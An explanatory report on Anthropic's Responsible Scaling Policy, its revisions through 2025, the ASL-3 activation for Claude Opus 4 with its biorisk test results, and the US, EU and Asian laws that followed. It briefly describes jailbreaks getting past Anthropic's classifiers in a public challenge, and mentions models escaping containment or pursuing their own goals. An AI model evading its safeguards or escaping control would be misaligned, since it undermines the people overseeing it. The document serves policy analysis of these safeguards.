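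The most direct complaint that readers had been misled came from a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an online discussion of the policy. The commenter called Anthropic's presentation misleading in practice, at least to people who work on AI safety, because the policy didn't strictly require a pause and Anthropic was unlikely to pause until its safeguards were good enough. The comparison with biosafety played no part in the complaint. If the commenter was right, expert readers had put too much trust in a promise that Anthropic stated in plain English.

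### Whether the policies delay regulation

The commenter with BSL-3 experience feared that voluntary commitments would let policymakers look as if they had acted when they had done very little, which would slow down real risk management. This person wanted professional risk managers to help write the rules. The argument assumes that governments want an easy way to appear active and that a company's policy is impressive enough to provide one. The biosafety name could help make a policy impressive, but the commenter liked the metaphor and didn't blame it.

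Another critic, who argued in 2023 that responsible scaling policies were poor risk management, also objected to a name, but it was "responsible scaling" rather than the biosafety vocabulary. The critic said several experts believed that a model at ASL-3 carried a 1% risk of catastrophe. If it did, the critic argued, a policy that allowed the model while giving the impression that the risks were under control would mislead policymakers, and "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name. The critic also expected defenders to answer every weakness by promising improvements in later versions, and asked for an example of any industry in which voluntary standards had become stricter within five years. Standards in aviation had become stricter, but over decades and after many crashes.

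Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of these policies, conceded part of this criticism in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk by a factor of ten and still leave a lot of it. He thought people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% risk of extinction on everyone, and that it would be bad if the word gave a false sense of security. He concluded that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right name, and that the commitments mattered more than the title.

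Christiano disagreed about regulation. He wrote that voluntary policies would never be enough, because not every company would adopt them and nobody would oversee them properly. But he thought they would give legislators information about what companies already do, a starting point that later rules could improve on, and practice with the procedures that regulation needs. He also expected them to "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". On this view, the policies lend legitimacy to regulation as well as to the companies. He admitted that he wasn't a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression of what policy experts thought.

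A commenter under his post was not persuaded, arguing that Anthropic had invented its own framework and ignored more thorough existing ones. If the company then lobbied governments to adopt its framework, the commenter argued, the result would be a perception of safety and a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. Amodei's speech at the British summit contains a partial answer. He said he did not want Anthropic's policy written literally into law, and hoped governments would take the best parts of several companies' policies and build testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight. That is a statement of intent by an interested party, and a company can support regulation while preferring rules that resemble its own.

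Some of what happened later supports Christiano. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* treated Anthropic's levels as a basis for measures that developers would "have to adhere to", so at least some researchers saw a voluntary scheme as a reason to ask for a stricter one. The commenter who found Anthropic's presentation misleading also thought that the policy had probably done much to prompt similar commitments elsewhere. The examples included OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, the Seoul commitments and SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to have safety and security protocols. To show that company policies delayed regulation, a critic would need a case in which a government dropped or weakened a rule because of them. Christiano's critics didn't offer one, although such decisions often leave no public trace.

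The dispute about later versions has a clearer answer. One defender had replied, correctly, that a single company can revise its policy much faster than an industry can revise a standard. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, but the revisions did not always make its commitments stricter. Collman and colleagues noticed that by March 2025 the company had removed its promise to plan its finances for a pause, and in 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause as well. The critic who doubted that voluntary promises would grow more ambitious was right about those two promises, which Anthropic could withdraw because no law required it to keep them.

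## October 2024 to May 2025: the levels are redefined, first used and reported in the press

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025, and then applied ASL-3 for the first time, to its Claude Opus 4 model. The revisions made the levels more like biosafety levels in some ways and less like them in others. They also removed the word "biosafety" from the policy.

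### Version 2.0: a name for safeguards only

Anthropic's first policy used "ASL-3" both for a dangerous model and for the safeguards such a model needed. Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, used it only for the safeguards and introduced the term "capability threshold" for what a model can do. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon would cross a threshold and need the ASL-3 safeguards. Biosafety has the same distinction, with risk groups for microbes and biosafety levels for precautions.

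Anthropic also divided each level into two standards, a split that biosafety levels don't have. The Deployment Standard guards against misuse, and the Security Standard guards against theft of the model's weights. A threshold can require one without the other, so a model could have ASL-3 security and ASL-2 deployment safeguards at the same time.

The change that mattered most for Claude Opus 4 was a shift in the burden of proof. In 2023 a model stayed at the lower level unless it did well on tests of dangerous abilities that Anthropic had chosen in advance. Under version 2.0, staff had to make a case that a new model was well short of each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold. This is closer to the 2009 biosafety chart's cautious approach to unfamiliar microbes. But new models still started at ASL-2, and Anthropic's chief executive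 and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

Anthropic made other parts of the policy less specific. It replaced the sixfold safety margin with informal forecasts, because testers couldn't yet say with confidence how large a margin they needed. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. It also replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with broader goals, such as withstanding persistent attempts at misuse. The biosafety manual is more concrete. For example, it specifies two self-closing doors for a BSL-3 laboratory.

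On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't fully followed the first version. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, according to Anthropic's version history, and the tests in one risk area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. They are a small example of the gap between form and practice that Meyer and Rowan predicted, except that Anthropic looked for the gap and published what it found.

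Version 2.0 doesn't mention biosafety. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still called the levels "Inspired by Biosafety Levels", but the same sentence described ASL-1 as a level for models with very basic capabilities, a usage Anthropic was giving up that day. The policy also dropped "containment", another word familiar from laboratories. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the old policy had been about containment, which covers both a model escaping by itself and a thief copying it, whereas the new one was only about security. He noted that the old policy hadn't really required protection against escape at ASL-3.

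### Version 2.1: the next level no longer comes first

In March 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a second weapons threshold and split its AI research threshold in two. The weapons thresholds have the prefix CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

- CBRN-3: the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use such a weapon.
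- CBRN-4: the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.
- AI R&D-4: the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.
- AI R&D-5: the model could dramatically speed up AI progress.

A capability threshold's number didn't always match that of the safeguards it required. CBRN-3 called for ASL-3 safeguards, but AI R&D-4 also called for ASL-3 security, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic now had two numbered scales that mostly lined up, like risk groups and biosafety levels, and people could confuse them in the same way.

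Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reason, given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might, for instance, become a capable AI researcher long before it could help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

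Of the three revisions, this one weakened the likeness to biosafety most. A laboratory preparing for BSL-3 work can look up what BSL-4 requires, because all four levels already exist. Anthropic's reasoning also casts some doubt on whether ranked levels suit AI at all. But microbes don't fall naturally into four groups either. Committees drew those lines, which are useful largely because many laboratories share them. Anthropic was the only company using its levels, so it had less to gain from keeping them orderly.

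### Version 2.2: a narrower ASL-3, eight days before launch

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and its one substantive change was to a footnote about theft by employees. ASL-3 security had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

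Anthropic argued that the biological threat it was concerned about would come from many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. An obvious objection is that a single thief could post the weights online for anyone to run without safeguards.

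Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its version history, while a commenter on an article about the launch said the company had quietly weakened its security requirements. Nothing Anthropic published shows whether it could have met the old requirements, though the timing raises the suspicion that it lowered them because it couldn't.

A laboratory can choose its biosafety level but can't redefine BSL-3. The select agent rules also require FBI checks on every insider with access. Anthropic still had some protections against its own staff, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, but its standard no longer required it to withstand an employee with that access.

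### How Claude Opus 4 came under ASL-3

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided to give its next top model ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not tests showed it needed them. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to get practice in running them.

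One Anthropic team tested the models, and another reviewed and criticised its findings. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision. Jared Kaplan, who had presented the levels to senators in 2023, had taken over that post in October 2024.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the best-known evidence, a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

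The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each group's score by the control group's and called the result "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Under Deloitte's updated grading, the previous model's uplift was 1.53.

Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and thought 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, within the acceptable range. But the groups were small, and the ratio is sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 20%, the uplift would have been about 3.2, and if it had averaged 30%, only 2.1. Anthropic concluded that 2.53 was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, so a higher score didn't mean that a plan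 would work.

The other biological tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% points to it | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat experts on 17 |
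| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| General laboratory research questions | Human level on all four tasks | Three of four |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

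Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it didn't find that the model had. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's exclusive for TIME, quoted Kaplan as saying that the company wanted "to bias towards caution". Under the 2023 rules, a result this ambiguous might have left the model at ASL-2.

A written plan is also weak evidence of what somebody could do in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no detectable advantage, but even the people without it did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to show much about Claude's effect. However, the results suggest that a lack of hands-on skill may protect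 the public less than many experts had assumed. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study.

### What the new safeguards did

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of AI models called classifiers. They check users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous answers. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also ran slower checks afterwards to spot jailbreaks, paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and exempted some vetted organisations from the classifiers.

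Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. One limits how much data can leave the systems where the company keeps them. Because the weights are large, a thief would need to move an unusual amount of data and could trigger an alarm before finishing.

Anthropic had some evidence that the classifiers worked. In a public challenge on an earlier version, which blocked questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions. Only four got answers to all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours' work. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller, and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer harmless questions, so it warned that they might be easier to get past.

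The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this requirement has several reasonable interpretations. Anthropic chose a "largely qualitative" one, which required it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter interpretations that would have covered unlikely routes or required perfect safeguards.

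That reading is sensible, since nobody could have met a standard of perfection. But Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, interpreted it and decided that the company had met it. Three outside organisations helped but had no authority to refuse approval. Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio contributed expertise, and the security company HackerOne helped run a programme that paid people to find jailbreaks before the launch.

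### The dispute over ASL-4

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. On the day Opus 4 launched, a freelance journalist pointed out that Anthropic was treating it as an ASL-3 model and had announced that the model didn't need ASL-4, but had never fully defined ASL-4. The journalist argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

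An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked, saying that the board has to approve changes. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching ASL-4.

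Anthropic had done part of what it promised. CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 describe what a model would have to do to need ASL-4 safeguards, so the company could meaningfully say that Opus 4 did not reach those thresholds. It had also run some tests for ASL-4, though it acknowledged that one, a set of questions about creative biology, had no clear threshold and was only weak evidence. But Anthropic had specified little about the safeguards themselves. It said that ASL-4 security would protect the weights against theft by states, and left the details of the weapons safeguards for "a future update".

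The October 2024 revision was only a partial answer, because Anthropic still promised in it to add the thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic didn't drop the commitment to define tests a level ahead until version 2.1, less than two months before the launch. One reader of the article defended Anthropic differently, asking whether it had technically broken its promise, since it had never concluded that Opus 4 required ASL-3. On the published evidence, Anthropic withdrew the promise before the launch and didn't violate the policy then in force, though this would hardly reassure anyone who had relied on the original version.

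The journalist's complaint that Anthropic made the change quietly is partly fair. The company explained it in the changelog attached to version 2.2, and the journalist noted in an updated article that a marked-up copy linked from the version history also discussed it. But in the version history's entry for version 2.1, Anthropic described "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to review all the thresholds, without saying that this commitment replaced an older promise.

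### What the press told readers

Three articles about the May 2025 launch, from TIME, TechRepublic and Xataka On, show how some journalists explained ASL-3. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) is the TechRepublic article. The last column shows whether each article names anyone outside Anthropic who checked the company's decision about the level.

| Article | Explains the levels through biosafety? | Says the policy is voluntary? | Names an outside checker? |
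|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME, May 22 | No | Yes | No |
| Crouse, TechRepublic, May 27 | No | No, calls it "internal" | No |
| Xataka On, undated, soon after the launch | Yes | Yes, in other words | No |

Of the three articles, one explained the levels through biosafety, two made clear that the policy was voluntary, and none named an outsider who checked compliance with it. Perrigo wrote that biosecurity experts had graded the planning trial, but that the company itself judged whether it was following its policy. Crouse mentioned outside firms, but they look for security threats rather than check compliance. Xataka On credited TIME with the point that companies can revise or ignore their own standards, so the two articles that described the policy as voluntary aren't independent.

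These articles are a convenience sample, too small to show how the press as a whole covered the launch. TIME is the only major general news outlet among them, and none is a newspaper or broadcaster. Coverage of the September 2023 launch is even harder to judge, because the only article available is VentureBeat's, which mentioned biosafety and mistakenly referred to "independent oversight". In 2025 Xataka On also mentioned biosafety but warned readers that nobody outside the companies enforces their standards. Two articles are too few to show whether the comparison to biosafety levels misleads journalists.

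Xataka On also used the outdated 2023 definitions, in which the levels described models. It said that current models "including Claude" appeared to be at ASL-2, in an article about a Claude model that Anthropic had just released under ASL-3. The writer may have taken both the definitions and the biosafety comparison from Anthropic's 2023 announcement, where they appeared together. The main text of the 2025 launch announcement doesn't mention biosafety, so a journalist who relied on it had no particular reason to make the comparison.

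Perrigo and Crouse explained ASL-3 without comparing it to biosafety levels. Perrigo described the level as a set of stricter safety measures for a model that might help a novice build a weapon, and Crouse described a system of tiers that matches security to what a model can do. Both explanations are accurate and easy to follow, which suggests that by 2025 a journalist didn't need the comparison to explain the levels clearly.

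## Laws and codes of practice from 2024 on: what they kept and what they left out

Lawmakers adopted the published document and the thresholds from the company frameworks, but mostly let the companies decide whether to arrange those thresholds in levels. California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a framework, and all three laws use the same words to allow thresholds with several tiers. The European Union's code of practice goes further and has its signatories define "systemic risk tiers" for the most serious dangers. None of these texts numbers its levels or refers to biosafety.

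### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

The first of these measures was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, five months after Anthropic published its policy. It would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, summarises what SB 1047 would have required.

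Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, protection against hackers and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not have released it.

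The bill set one legal standard, "unreasonable risk", instead of a series of levels. That standard would have applied regardless of the thresholds a company chose for itself. But the bill's institutions were closer to those of biosafety than Anthropic's policy was. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, and required each developer to hire an outside auditor.

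A first offence that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Critics had used almost the same phrase about company frameworks. Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols with enforceable consequences, and asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend how to regulate the most advanced models.

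### California's SB 53 makes tiers optional

Wiener's second attempt became law on September 29, 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including safeguards, computer security, incidents and the use of outside assessors.

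One of the ten is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The word "may" makes the tiers optional, so a company can use a series of levels like Anthropic's or a single threshold for each danger. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a copy of the current California statute, has the same wording.

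The law doesn't specify where thresholds should lie or what safeguards should follow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company with weak thresholds could comply by describing them accurately.

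The word "tier" also appears in the committee's analysis with other meanings. The "two-tiered system of requirements" gives smaller developers lighter duties, and an earlier version of the bill had a "multitiered" scale of penalties. Neither grades models or safeguards, so anyone searching for the word would overestimate how much the legislature took from company policies.

Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, Anthropic could break a promise in its policy without breaking any law specific to such policies. Now California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define tests one safety level ahead. If SB 53 had applied then, and the withdrawal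 had counted as a material change, the company would have had to justify it publicly.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. This provision comes closest to addressing the complaint that companies enjoy credibility they haven't earned. It probably wouldn't cover the name "AI Safety Level", because Anthropic never claimed that its levels came with biosafety inspections, and the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It would apply more clearly to a company that falsely claimed to have met its ASL-3 standard.

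SB 53's ten subjects also include how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. SB 53 doesn't reverse that choice, because it requires a company to describe its practices but sets no minimum. The description must still address insiders.

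### New York and Illinois copy California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, found that the amended act closely tracks California's law.

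New York's provision on thresholds is the same as California's, including the words that make tiers optional. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows one difference in the introductory sentence, which requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording could support a demand for more information, but it doesn't require a stricter threshold.

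In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature's closing statement of intent, about transparency and due care, has the same wording as California's except that "and" replaces "but".

New York's law adds an overseer, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law, and the attorney general can also enforce some of the duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The final version doesn't require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

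Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the significant step beyond California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise repeats California's list of ten subjects, with the same optional tiers. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028.

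The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with permitted redactions, and to send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

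The Illinois Act's audit requirement supplies part of what Anthropic left out when it borrowed from biosafety, but the developer hires and pays its own auditor, whereas government inspectors visit laboratories that hold select agents. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and, through it, with the company's own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is in the right place, so a clean report would show that the company had kept its promises but would be little evidence that those promises were adequate.

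Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly statement of who they are, who owns them and whom to contact. This is a little like the registration of laboratories that hold select agents, except that nobody inspects the developers first or issues a certificate.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Levi and colleagues call them part of an "emerging patchwork". The first description is right about thresholds, for which all three laws use identical wording. California chose that wording and the other two states copied it, so the three laws don't count as three independent decisions in favour of tiers.

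### The European code's systemic risk tiers

The European Union uses graded categories in two ways. Its main AI law, the AI Act, sorts uses of AI by risk. The law firm Kennedys describes a range from bans, through strict requirements for high-risk systems, to transparency duties for less risky applications. A program that screens job applicants is high-risk because of what an employer does with it, even if the software is simple.

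These classes can't have come from Anthropic's levels, because the European Commission proposed them in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published any. They also depend mainly on where and how people use a system, not on what a model can do.

European lawmakers later added separate duties for general-purpose models, with the strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act gives little detail on how.

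The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in that detail in its Safety and Security chapter, published on July 10. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act's compulsory duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign must comply with the Act in another way.

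In the code, a systemic risk tier corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk from a model. The developer writes its own tiers, which must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do, although the developer may add other measures, such as an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above what the current model has reached.

The European code requires signatories to use tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For any other systemic risk, they may use a different test if tiers don't suit. None of the other instruments requires tiers, and the code binds only the companies that choose to sign it.

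A signatory must also explain which safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must leave a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it shouldn't go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

This is much closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy than anything in the American laws. Both match safeguards to abilities, leave a margin for error and provide for stopping. The rule about an unreached tier resembles Anthropic's early promise, by then withdrawn, to define the next level before it was needed. But the code requires only one unreached tier for each risk, so a signatory could meet the requirement with effectively a single threshold. The code also has no common scale, so one company's second tier for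 biological weapons needn't match another's.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might show where global expectations are heading.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the nearest Asian equivalent in binding law. Developers of models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The Act's "high-impact" category covers AI for sensitive uses such as health care, and is closer to the EU's high-risk class than to a level of dangerous ability. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

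China's nearest equivalent, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, is advisory. A national standards committee published it in September 2025. It proposes grading risks by the setting in which a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used, which combines the European focus on use with the companies' focus on ability. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had published a separate voluntary framework for dangerous abilities. It places models in green, yellow and red zones, terms taken from traffic lights rather than biosafety levels.

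### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Biosafety or numbered safety levels? | Tiers or thresholds | Who sets them | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No | One legal test, "unreasonable risk" | The legislature, with guidance from a state board | Outside auditor; attorney general | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 (2025) | No | Thresholds; tiers optional | The developer | Attorney general; no required audit | $1 million per violation |
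| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | No | Same wording as California | The developer | State financial services office; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | No | Same wording as California | The developer | Yearly outside auditor from 2028; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | No | Tiers required for four dangers | The developer, which must justify them | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
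| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | No | A computing threshold | The government | Science ministry | 30 million won |
| China's governance framework 2.0 (2025) | No biosafety scale | Risk grades | Guidance from a standards committee | Nobody, under the framework itself | None |

Under all three American laws enacted so far and the European code, the developer sets the thresholds, as Anthropic did with its levels.

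### A worked example: a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In the company's tests, people without laboratory training write far better plans for a biological weapon with the model than with the internet alone. The company wants to sell access to the model.

Under SB 1047, the company would have faced a legal test it hadn't written. It would have had to decide whether the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, add reasonable safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk remained unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance.

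Under SB 53, the first step is to decide whether this danger counts as a catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident, by giving "expert-level assistance" with such a weapon. It excludes information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, which is similar to the comparison with search engines and textbooks in Anthropic's first policy. The company might argue that its model only repeats what textbooks contain, but its own test results would count against this, because participants who had only the internet did much worse.

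If the danger does count, the company's duties depend on its framework. Suppose the framework requires filters on dangerous biology questions once a model gives novices significant help. If the company releases such a model without the filters, it has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million. A competitor with an identical model might have a framework that requires filters only when a model could help a government's weapons programme. The competitor could then release its model unfiltered without breaking its framework, as long as it describes its thresholds and test results honestly.

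By the day of release, both companies must publish a report that summarises the risk assessment, its results and the part outsiders played in it. Neither has to report the test result as a "critical safety incident", because for this kind of danger the law defines an incident as harm that has already happened.

New York requires much the same, with a more detailed framework and a higher penalty for repeat violations. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would also examine both companies. The auditor should catch the first company if it skipped the filters, but would have no reason under the Act to fault the second for its lenient threshold. Laws of this type give companies some reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking each specific promise. Publicity and customers give them reason to promise more, and it is too early to know which pressure is stronger.

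A signatory to the European code would have less freedom. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists easier access to biological weapons among the systemic risks the code addresses, and this risk falls within the four dangers for which tiers are compulsory. The lenient competitor would have to explain to the AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, why its tiers keep the risk acceptable even though the model already helps novices. It would also have to apply a safety margin, normally bring in independent evaluators, and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale. If the Commission found a breach of the underlying Act, the fine for a company of this size could reach $60 million, or 3% of its revenue, compared with a maximum of 0.05% for one violation in California.

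In South Korea, the company would have to assess the risk, reduce it, and report to the ministry. In China, the governance framework would advise caution, though other rules on releasing AI services to the public might apply.

None of these rules would tell the company to put the model at Level 3.

### Whether company frameworks were the foundation

GovAI and Anthropic have argued that company frameworks became a foundation for these laws. Both have a stake in that conclusion, since Anthropic wrote the first such framework and Markus Anderljung, a senior GovAI researcher, was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the European code. His role also gave GovAI a close view of how at least one of these texts was written.

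California's findings support them. In the opening section of SB 53, the legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice". It added that some did not report consistently enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. The lawmakers were evidently building on what companies did and trying to fix its weaknesses. Christiano had predicted in 2023 that voluntary policies would give legislators this kind of starting point.

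The wording of SB 53 changed in the same direction. Earlier versions used SB 1047's term, "safety and security protocol". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments in early September 2025 replaced it with "frontier AI framework". Meta had given its policy the same title in February 2025, and the Seoul commitments used the term "safety framework". The committee didn't explain the change, so the resemblance may be a coincidence, but the new term sounds more like those in the industry's documents than the old one did.

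Anthropic made the connection explicit in its letter supporting the bill, writing that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also warned that without a law, companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Pointing to existing practice can help a bill, because opponents find it harder to call a requirement unworkable if several companies already meet it. The letter shows what Anthropic wanted legislators to think, but not whether the argument changed any votes.

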